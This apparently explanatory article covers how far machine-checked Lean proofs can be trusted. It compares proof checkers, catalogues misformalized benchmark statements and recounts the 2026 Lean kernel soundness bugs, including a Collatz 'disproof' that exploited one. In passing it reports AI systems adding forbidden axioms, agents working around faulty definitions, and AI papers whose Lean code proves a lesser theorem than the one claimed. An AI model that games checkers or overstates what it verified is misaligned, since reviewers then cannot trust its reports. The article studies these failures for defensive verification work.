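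AXLE's `verify_proof` is much faster, partly because it compiles the challenge and the submission with a copy of Mathlib that is already in memory. It skips replay, so it can accept an unchecked theorem stored by a metaprogram. Axiom Math's documentation describes this as a known limitation that the company doesn't expect to address, and refers users with untrusted code to stricter tools.

Xin and colleagues also ran SafeVerify on the 1,000 requests that they used to compare the other two checkers, with the same ten-minute limit.

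| | verify_proof | SafeVerify | Comparator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it compares | Declarations in a running copy of Lean | Two compiled files | Two text exports |
| Second kernel check | No | Yes, except imports | Yes |
| Median time | 0.97 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 95.7 seconds |
| Total time | 2.6 hours | 10.3 hours | 42 hours |
| Requests without a verdict | 0 | 1 | 62 |

`verify_proof` and SafeVerify agreed on 992 of 999 requests, but most of the requests were failed proofs that both tools rejected. In all seven disagreements, SafeVerify rejected a proof that `verify_proof` and the third checker accepted. Those two accepted only 58 proofs between them, so SafeVerify rejected about one good proof in eight.

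The cause was harmless. Lean lets an author mark a lemma or definition as private to its file, and stores it under a name that includes the file's name. A private definition in a challenge therefore had a different name in the submission. SafeVerify searched for the name used in the challenge and reported the declaration as missing, although the main theorem was identical. Moalla and colleagues compile each submission under the same relative file path as the original, which should prevent this.

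### Correct proofs that a checker rejects

A strict check can reject a proof for reasons unrelated to whether its theorem is true. Patel (December 2025) reported in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* that AI-written solutions to problems from several benchmarks all compiled without `sorry`, but some failed SafeVerify.

| Model | Compiled without `sorry` | Passed SafeVerify |
| --- | --- | --- |
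| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

About a tenth of the solutions failed, mostly because they used `native_decide`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms, despite instructions not to. Patel hadn't told the models to avoid `native_decide`, and many of its uses were harmless. One solution used it to show that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, which an ordinary tactic can prove without relying on the compiler. Another used it for an entire Putnam problem about pairs of subsets of the numbers 1 to 10, having the computer check all of the just over a million pairs. The answer was right, but a contestant could not have checked that many pairs by hand.

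A competition therefore has good reason to refuse compiled calculations, but other rejections help nobody.

#### Version mismatches

Compiled Lean files generally work only with the version of Lean that produced them. When James Hanson first tried Comparator in January 2026, it stopped with the message "incompatible header" before comparing anything. Böving explained that the export tool had to use the same Lean version as the project. Hanson tried matching all the versions but got the same error. Comparator worked only after Hanson went back to an older release of Lean. Kim Morrison then arranged for every new Lean release to have matching versions of Comparator and the export tool.

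SafeVerify has had separate branches for older proofs, such as one for Lean 4.9.0 to check DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solutions. Lean Eval reads the Lean and library versions from each submission and selects an approved configuration to match. Version mismatches are a nuisance but rarely mislead anyone, because an error about a file header is hard to mistake for a judgment about the mathematics.

#### Differences in form

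A wrongful rejection is harder to recognize when a checker reports that two statements don't match. Eric Wieser warned in Patel's thread that identical text in two files can produce different terms. Lean generates helper declarations as it compiles a file, and their names can depend on what came earlier in the file.

A standard opening line can also change a statement. Thomas Zhu, describing how his team checked the AI system Seed-Prover, said that putting `open Classical` before a theorem had occasionally caused a false rejection. With that line, Lean may use the axiom of choice instead of a specific algorithm to decide a yes-or-no condition in the statement. The two versions always give the same answer, but they are different terms, and unfolding their definitions doesn't make them equal. The team inspected these cases by hand to make sure they weren't tricks.

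By default, `verify_proof` simplifies both statements before comparing them, so it accepts some differences that a literal comparison would reject. This simplification wouldn't have helped Seed-Prover, whose check already accepted statements that were equal by definition.

The submitter can often fix such a rejection by copying the challenge's version of the statement into the file and deriving it from the version already proved. The kernel then checks the derivation, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the difference is harmless. This should work whenever the two statements are equivalent.

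#### Time limits

Comparator hit its ten-minute limit on 62 of the 1,000 requests in the comparison by Xin and colleagues. At most one of those 62 proofs could have been good, because the results for SafeVerify imply that `verify_proof` accepted at most 59 proofs in total, and Comparator finished and accepted 58 of them.

Long proofs are more likely to exceed a time limit because they take longer to replay. Someone checking a single important result can remove the limit, but a public service needs one to prevent a submission from occupying a machine indefinitely. AXLE stops every ordinary request after 15 minutes.

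### Problems that ask for an answer

Some problems require the solver to supply a number, a definition or a yes-or-no answer as well as a proof. A strict comparison would reject every solution to them, because the challenge has `sorry` where the solution has an answer. Comparator therefore lets the challenge's author list definitions that the solver may fill in. It checks the axioms and requires each definition's name and type to match the challenge, but it accepts any value that makes the theorem provable.

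That is enough when any correct value will do. If a challenge asks for a number greater than 37, then 38 is a good solution. But many problems implicitly require an informative answer. Lean FRO gives the example of a challenge that asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Its author wants "true" or "false", but the solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation says that solutions of this kind always need an additional check, possibly by a person.

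`verify_proof` has the same gap. According to Axiom Math's documentation, solvers are usually supposed to give a closed-form answer, meaning an explicit expression, but people disagree on what counts as closed form. However, to show that a problem of this kind has no solution, the submitter has to prove that every possible answer fails.

SafeVerify lets the solver change any definition that depends on an unfinished one, which can be more freedom than the challenge's author intended. Suppose a challenge leaves a function f blank and defines a scoring rule g that uses f. The solver is supposed to supply only f, but SafeVerify also accepts a different body for g, so the solver can rewrite the rule that scores the answer. Comparator avoids this if the author lists only f as a definition the solver may supply.

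Removing the blank altogether is better where possible. For a yes-or-no question, the challenge can state the conjecture and accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, as Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark does. They extended the idea to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which has a numerical answer. It asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each value, so the solver has no definition to supply.

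This works only when there is a short list of possible answers. If a problem asks for a formula, someone still has to read the formula and decide whether it answers the question.

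## Does the formal statement mean what the mathematician meant?

Comparator can confirm that a submission proves the theorem in the challenge file, but the file's author may have written down the wrong theorem. Kevin Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, from the Xena blog, was only two lines long. It compiled but was false, because it allowed zero, which Lean counts as a natural number. Fermat meant positive whole numbers, so a correct version has to exclude zero:

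```
def FermatCorrected : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 3 ≤ n →
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The number c needs no condition of its own, because the sum of two positive numbers can't equal 0ⁿ.

A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the mathematics it is supposed to express. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separated the question "Is it a theorem?" from the question "What theorem is it?" His example was Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine can decide whether a proof follows the rules of a logic, but it can't decide whether the result is Fermat's Last Theorem, because Fermat's claim is in ordinary mathematical language and somebody has to compare the formal statement with it.

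### How a statement can go wrong

Each row of this table makes one change to the correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. All the resulting versions would compile.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Allow a, b and c to be zero | False, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³ |
| Require n to be 4 and also an odd prime | Empty, since no such n exists |
| Claim aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for some n ≥ 3 instead of every n ≥ 3 | True, but much weaker |
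| Let a, b and c be real numbers | False, since c can be the cube root of 2 |
| Write the claim as (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ ≠ 1, still with natural numbers | False, since Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 and (2/2)³ + (1/2)³ becomes 1 |

The version with "some n" has an easy proof. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ shrinks as n grows. This sum equals 1 at n = 3, so it is less than 1 at n = 4, which means a⁴ + b⁴ < c⁴.

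#### False statements

A missing condition often makes a statement false. One problem in CombiBench, the combinatorics benchmark, is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be different, so all 997 could be in the same place, which would give only one red point.

The order of "for every" and "there is" can have the same effect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of open problems, gives the example of Erdős problem 944. The problem is whether a certain kind of graph that needs k colours exists for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1. An early version of the formal statement fixed the set of vertices before choosing k, and no finite set of vertices is large enough for every k. The corrected version lets the vertices depend on k and r.

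#### Contradictory hypotheses

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, nothing satisfies them, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is. Zero often causes this too. In one problem from the FormalMath benchmark, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ for every positive n, and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version doesn't exclude n = 0. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence therefore meets the condition, and a prover can derive the conclusion from 0 = 1.

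The CombiBench problem about the smallest period of a sequence, mentioned earlier, has the same flaw. To express that N is the smallest period, the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and it counts as a period of every sequence because shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it. The condition should have covered only positive numbers.

#### Weakened claims

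Competition problems often have two parts, and a formal version may include only one. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires solvers to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and to find when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, contain only the inequality. A 1981 problem in the same benchmark requires the value of f(4, 1981), but the Lean statement requires only a rule for calculating each value of f(4, y) from the previous one.

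Extra hypotheses also make a problem easier. The formal version of a 1990 competition problem included three hypotheses that certain expressions were not zero, which the original contestants had to work out for themselves. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) removed them.

#### Wrong definitions

A formal statement can have the right form but use the wrong concept. For example, the list 1, 1, 2 has three entries, but the set of those numbers has only two, so confusing lists with sets can change the answer to a counting problem. It is also easy to confuse closed sets with compact sets, or continuous functions with differentiable ones.

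An error in a definition affects everything built on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that formalized textbooks' worth of logic. Agents that inherited a faulty declaration tended to work around it instead of correcting it, and the wrong statements accumulated until somebody had to undo the entire chain. Agents also wrote definitions so loose that unintended objects satisfied them, which made later lemmas trivial to prove.

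#### Library conventions

Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. Dividing by zero gives 0, as does taking the real square root of a negative number. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions save authors from proving that a divisor isn't zero every time they write a fraction, but they cause trouble when a statement includes one of these cases by accident.

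In one FormalMath problem, the task is to prove that a set M is a proper subset of a set N. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, so its first values are 2, 5, 10 and 17. N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b, so its first values are 2, 1, 2, 5 and 10. N therefore contains everything in M plus the number 1. But in Lean's natural numbers, subtraction gives 0 when the result would be negative, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1 to 4 and the first four values of N are all 5. N no longer contains 1 or 2, which makes it a proper subset of M and the formal statement false.

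Two misreadings combined in the Lean version of a problem from the 2017 Putnam competition. The problem is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The Lean statement has `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1)/2. Infinitely many coefficients must be 1, because a sum of finitely many powers of 2/3 is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, which can't equal 3/2. The series for f(1) therefore diverges. Mathlib gives a divergent sum the value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational, and the Lean statement is false.

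*Maestro* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents for writing Lean proofs, lists this among 22 benchmark statements that the system disproved. Six of the others came from FATE-X, the set of 100 advanced algebra problems, so a prover could prove at most 94 statements in a version with those six errors.

### Errors that begin in the source

If a mathematical statement is false, a faithful formal translation of it is false too. In one problem from ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark, the source gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ as the solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, where u stands for y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the source's formula has u and x swapped. For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the original equation 28 and the right side 40.

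*Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how well AI systems translate statements into Lean, lists 18 defective statements in its own benchmark. Many were already false in the source. One makes a claim about "any proper normal subgroup" that fails for the trivial subgroup. Others use an undefined symbol or interval.

Mathematicians also leave conditions unstated because their readers will supply them. In Problem 58 of his problem list, Ben Green takes two sets, each containing at least N^0.49 of the numbers from 1 to N, and asks whether adding a number from one set to a number from the other must sometimes give a composite number. Readers in the field understand that N is large, but an early Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A prover could have used that example to disprove the Lean statement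 without answering Green's question.

### Defect counts in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for suspicious patterns in Lean statements and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in all. The programs gave 4,833 warnings. These were the main types:

| Warning | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Division where the divisor might be zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that might stop at zero | 796 |
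| Functions such as square root or logarithm outside their usual domain | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers that might round | 538 |
| Use of an axiom | 199 |
| A counterexample to the statement | 79 |

Most of these warnings don't establish an error. The division checker reports a fraction whenever it can't prove automatically that the divisor is nonzero, even if the statement guarantees this. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them but kept all the confirmed faults. The total also counts some problems several times, because seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F.

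The 398 faults that the programs could certify are firmer evidence. They include ProverBench's 199 axioms. FormalMath had no axioms, but it had 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, about one for every 40. The real rate of misformalization is probably higher, since programs of this kind can't detect when a formal statement omits a hypothesis or covers only half the problem.

Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified faults that made them impossible to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Weakened statements raised scores instead. Provers scored lower on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had restored the missing content. A benchmark with both kinds of error can therefore produce a plausible score that is a poor measure of the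 prover's ability.

### False statements that survived an AI's review

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes about 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, the study of how well a model fitted to one sample will do on new data. People designed the proofs and divided them into lemmas, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the Lean code. Over about 500 hours of supervised work, the researchers found three false statements that the AI had missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work.

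One lemma needed a limit on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), where the covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that can cover a set. Its hypothesis was only that every covering number is finite, which doesn't limit how fast they grow as ε shrinks. Another lemma used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. This works if the curve falls steadily from the rectangle's top left corner, but the lemma also allowed curves that rise. In the third lemma, at least one of several conditions was supposed to hold, but for some parameter values none did.

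The AI didn't prove any of the three statements. It kept reporting `sorry` and suggested increasingly drastic changes to the proofs, until people constructed counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues describe the danger as a successful proof of a false statement, but their cases don't show that, and a sound kernel won't accept such a proof. It can accept a proof of a true statement that isn't what the mathematician meant, and then no persistent `sorry` alerts anyone.

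They advise treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement. In the logic project, too, an agent repeatedly failed on cases created by one rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the dependencies and found that the rule lacked a condition. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* similarly says that broken proofs often mean the theorem is wrong, but it offers this as the field's folklore, without data.

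### Lean code that proves a different theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, many with Lean code. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

By November, Buzzard had counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (about 13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one of the papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an inequality in commutative algebra that dates from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected that the code for a paper on the homotopy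 hypothesis had the same problem.

OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression was that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. These 38 cases aren't misformalizations in the usual sense, since the formal theorems may express the intermediate results correctly. But a reader who sees a paper with Lean code would be mistaken to assume that Lean has checked the result in the title. Buzzard had no reason to think the other statements were wrong, but he noted that nobody had systematically compared them with the papers.

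A partial formalization can still cover the main point. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but that doesn't follow from the Lean theorem.

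### How much a reader has to check

Anyone who knows Lean can check Buzzard's two lines in a few seconds. In research mathematics, the theorem's statement may be just as short, but the definitions it relies on can take up thousands of lines.

The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, is an example. A Lean statement of it proposed for the Formal Conjectures collection needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which lacks concepts such as the cycle class map. None of this code proves the conjecture, but a reader has to understand it to know which conjecture the file states.

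The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions mentioned earlier. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Stating it therefore requires definitions of all 26, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions in Tau Ceti.

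### Whether a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard thinks "by far the strongest evidence" that the classification's formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. His argument is sound for one kind of error, the kind that makes the statement false. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

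The argument doesn't work for errors that make the list too long. If the list contained an extra group that isn't simple, every finite simple group would still be on it, and the theorem would still be true. If the definition of one family were so loose that it admitted every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and almost trivial. A proof of the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple, would rule out the extra group but not the loose definition. To rule out the loose definition, someone has to read it or prove that it excludes the groups it should.

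A proof's value as evidence also depends on how hard the real theorem is. Suppose that out of 100 formal statements, 80 are correct, 10 are false and 10 are too weak, and that a prover proves all the weak ones. It can't prove the false ones. If the theorems are already known and the prover succeeds on 90% of the correct statements, it proves 72 correct statements and 10 weak ones. A proof then raises the chance that a statement is correct from 80% to 88%.

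If they are famous open problems and the prover succeeds on only 5% of the correct statements, it proves 4 correct statements and the same 10 weak ones, so the chance that a proved statement is correct falls to 29%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people should reread the statement when a prover quickly proves a hard conjecture.

Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved the Lean version of Erdős problem 124 without human help. People noticed only afterward that the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a statement can let a prover succeed "on a technicality", and that the risk is greater when an AI also wrote the statement.

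Buzzard's case is much stronger, because mathematicians had already proved the classification and Axiom's system formalized that long proof. If the formal statement had a trivial proof, most of the work would have been unnecessary. But an AI following a published argument might not notice a shortcut, so a long proof is useful but inconclusive evidence that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant.

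### Reading the statement

After a trusted checker accepts a proof, a reader still has to examine its assumptions, its statement and the definitions behind the statement. Pollack considered this no harder than reading an ordinary theorem statement. His view is reasonable for Fermat's Last Theorem, but less so for 5,600 lines of group theory written by an AI.

The amount to read is also growing quickly. Hales mentions ATLAS, a project in which a group at Meta used AI to formalize a large part of 26 textbooks, and another project that aims to translate all known mathematics into code.

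Experts can miss errors in their own definitions. In *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022), a team that formalized a set theory technique in Isabelle recalls typing in proofs they knew by heart and assuming that some definitions matched their expectations. Their intuition guided them through proofs even when the formal objects weren't quite the ones they had in mind. They also warn that automatic tactics can exploit inconsistent definitions without warning, so that the problem appears only much later.

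Language models can help people decide what to read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but about three quarters of its error reports were wrong. The two models they tested were best at noticing wrong definitions and missing content, and worst at judging whether a translation preserved the meaning. Both models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

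Lean's `autoImplicit` setting can make mistyped names easier to overlook. When it is on, Lean treats certain undeclared names as new variables. If an AI mistypes a name, the file may still compile, but with a theorem about an arbitrary object instead of the intended one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning the setting off so that the mistyped name causes a compilation error.

#### When the displayed text is misleading

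Readers see text, but the checker works on an internal structure that a parser builds from it. Pollack warned that people who don't understand how the two correspond can't believe anything the checker reports, however reliable its kernel is. He wanted every proof assistant to have a simple official notation that it could both read and print.

Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) turned this into a test, which Kubota summarized on the Isabelle mailing list as a system "being able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself". If a system prints a theorem and then parses that text as something else, its display can't be trusted. Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems. Mark Adams, who audited the Kepler proof, later designed HOL Zero's printer to pass the test, partly by adding type labels wherever a formula would otherwise be ambiguous.

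A statement can pass this test and still deceive the reader. In the earlier example where `+` means multiplication, Lean prints `1 + 0 = 0` and, in the same file, reads it back as the same theorem. Lean treats `+` as multiplication in both steps, but the theorem looks false to a reader who takes `+` to mean addition. Comparing the statement with a trusted challenge file catches this trick.

Lean's display helps more with honest mistakes. It prints the Putnam expression as `f 1 / 2`, and the spaces make the grouping easier to see than in the author's `f 1/2`. A reader who is still unsure can have Lean show the expression without its usual notation.

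### Testing the statement

A prover can also test a statement before anyone tries to prove it. Each test is good at finding only some kinds of error.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for a counterexample | False statements with a simple counterexample | Empty and weakened theorems |
| Try to prove the negation | False statements, including those without a simple counterexample | Empty and weakened theorems |
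| Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | Empty theorems | False and weakened statements |
| Prove expected consequences | Weakened claims and wrong definitions | Errors that don't affect the chosen consequences |
| Compare independent formalizations | Differences between the versions | Mistakes that the versions share |

Searching for counterexamples takes little computation. Trying the numbers 0 to 3 is enough to refute Buzzard's statement. Isabelle has had tools for this since about 2010. Nitpick looks for small finite counterexamples, and Quickcheck can test a statement on random values. Such tools are harder to build for Lean because its types are richer, and they are of little use for a statement about topological spaces whose only known counterexamples are infinite and complicated.

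An AI prover can try to prove the negation of any statement, which is how Maestro found its 22 errors. The kernel checks each disproof, so the formal statement is certainly false. For an open problem, someone then has to find out whether the mathematical conjecture is false too. The counterexample usually makes this clear. If it is N = 1 or 997 points in the same place, the formal statement is probably missing a condition.

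One example that satisfies all the hypotheses is enough to show that a theorem isn't empty. No such example exists for the CombiBench problem about periods. The test needs care with theorems that say something doesn't exist. An author can state Fermat's Last Theorem with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and the usual conditions as hypotheses, and a contradiction as the conclusion. No example satisfies those hypotheses, because the theorem is true. The tester should leave out the equation and check only that the remaining conditions can all hold together.

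The best way to find a weakened claim is to check whether the formal statement implies the consequences it should. The correct form of Fermat's Last Theorem implies the case n = 7 in one line, by substituting 7 for n, but the version with "some n" doesn't. However, a strong prover might prove the case n = 7 from scratch, without using the statement being tested. The tester should therefore require a short proof, or choose a consequence that nobody can prove independently.

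Independent formalizations can reveal an omission that a single reader would miss. In the triangle problem from 1983, Harmonic's version includes the condition for equality and several other versions omit it, so comparing them reveals the omission. Ideally, the people or AI systems writing the versions don't see each other's work, and a prover then shows that the versions are equivalent.

The equivalence proof has the same problem. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once both versions have proofs, proving them equivalent adds nothing. Comparing their definitions is more informative. For example, one can prove that both versions of "sporadic group" describe exactly the same groups. Even then, two authors can make the same mistake. If both work from a source that has "for all N" where the mathematician meant "for all large N", they may produce equivalent statements that are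 both false.

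## Can the proof checker itself accept a false proof?

A correct formal statement doesn't help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof of it. A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Researchers found several such bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, mostly with the help of AI. A supposed disproof of a famous conjecture revealed the best-known one.

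### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has never found an exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, written with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda, the independent kernel that Comparator can run as a second check. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a short proof of `False`, Lean's proposition for a contradiction, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness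 Bug #14576*, 2026) and released a corrected version the same day.

Gopinathan's reduction made the fault much easier to find. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture could have been genuine, so a reader would have had to search the whole project for a flaw. A proof of `False` that uses no extra axioms almost certainly means the checker has a bug, and a short proof leaves few places to look for it.

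#### What the kernel left unchecked

The bug was in the way the kernel handled nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists every way to construct its values. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A type is nested if its values can hold other values of the same type inside a container, as `Tree` does in this simplified example:

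```
inductive Box (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Box α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree 7 → Tree
```

A `Box α n` holds one value of type `α` and is labeled with a number `n`. The label is a phantom parameter, meaning it appears in the box's type but doesn't affect the box's contents. A tree is either a leaf or a node, and a node holds a box with another tree inside.

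To check `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Box Tree 7` with a temporary type, a box that can hold only trees, and then checks the simplified definition. The temporary type omits the label, 7, so the kernel never checked that the label was a number. An author could replace the 7 with an expression that broke the typing rules, and the kernel would still accept the definition.

The rest of the kernel relies on accepted definitions obeying the typing rules, so an expression that broke them in this position could lead to a proof of `False`. Any statement follows from `False`, so Kumar could have used the same bug to "prove" the Collatz conjecture instead of its negation.

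Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the label and reports an error. To trigger it, an author had to write a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator alone offered no protection. The export preserved the faulty definition, and Lean's kernel made the same mistake during the replay.

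De Moura calls this an implementation bug. Lean's logic doesn't allow the proof, but the program that applies the logic left out a step.

#### How the proof got past nanoda

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust. It checks the labels that Lean's kernel skipped, so it should have rejected Kumar's proof. But the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug.

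That bug involved projections, expressions that take one component out of a structure, such as the first number of a pair. Each projection includes the name of the structure's type, and the old nanoda didn't check that name. Kumar's proof had a faulty expression in the position that Lean's kernel never inspected. The old nanoda inspected the expression but missed that kind of fault.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

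### The bug hunt of July and August 2026

Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug three days before Kumar published his project, after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to prove anything, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram in that position already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug didn't affect Comparator.

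After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI that specialized in cybersecurity. It found more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the release of August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs. Six of them dealt with known or possible soundness bugs:

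| Fault in Lean's kernel | Soundness bug? | Did it affect Comparator? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed stray variables in one kind of declaration (Hulin's bug) | Yes | No |
| Didn't check phantom parameters in nested types (Kumar's bug) | Yes | Yes |
| Had an error in its module system | Yes | No |
| Failed to recognize some types as possible propositions | Yes | Yes |
| Let users choose names that clashed with its internal names for nested types | Yes | No |
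| Checked too little for stray variables elsewhere | Possibly | No |

The fault with propositions is the only other one that affected Comparator. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, but two values of an ordinary type, such as 0 and 1, can differ. If a kernel misclassifies a proposition as an ordinary type, an author may be able to prove that two of the proposition's proofs are both equal and different.

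The other six changes mostly made the kernel check more of its own assumptions. For nested types, it now checks that the parameters behave as parameters, as well as checking their types. The developers added tests based on the Collatz exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean checkers. Comparator's online version now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track new versions of nanoda daily.

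Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. Claude helped find seven in Rocq. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) attributes earlier Rocq bugs to the kernel's handling of pattern matching in recursive functions, and says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. He had also proved that Lean's type theory is consistent if a slightly extended form of standard set theory is. But that proof didn't cover nested inductive types, which Lean 4's kernel handles. Lean 3's clean record is also hard to interpret because nobody had searched its kernel with AI of the kind available in 2026.

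### How independent the checkers are

Checking a proof with a second kernel can reduce the risk of accepting a false one. Suppose, for illustration, that two kernels each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting a certain faulty proof. If their errors are independent, both will accept it only one time in a million. This approach works well for accidental mistakes, but less well against an author who knows of a bug in each kernel and looks for one proof that triggers both.

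The kernels also have to be different enough. Carneiro's lean4lean is a separate program in a different language from the official kernel, but it had the Collatz bug too. Carneiro had modelled its treatment of inductive types on the official C++ code, and both lacked the same check. Running lean4lean after the official kernel would not have given any extra protection in this case. Running nanoda would have, because it checked the label.

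De Moura still considers independent checking effective, since the Collatz proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He adds that users need current versions of both. The later bug hunt supports him, because nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam's AI found. But de Moura describes the hunt as a search of Lean's kernel, so it is weaker evidence of how nanoda would perform against someone who searched both programs for bugs to combine.

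### The argument over kernel size

Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, published his criticism two days after the fix. He blames the Collatz bug on a poor design choice, because he thinks Lean's kernel contains too much. He contrasts it with systems that start from a few simple rules and derive everything else. Borrowing a phrase from Bertrand Russell, he calls it "theft" to add inductive types to the kernel as a new rule and "honest toil" to construct them from existing rules.

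Defining the even numbers, which are the numbers reachable from 0 by repeatedly adding 2, shows the work involved. The developer can describe an operation that takes a set S and returns the set containing 0 and n + 2 for every n in S, instead of adding a kernel rule for such definitions. The even numbers are the smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged, and ordinary set theory is enough to prove that such a set exists.

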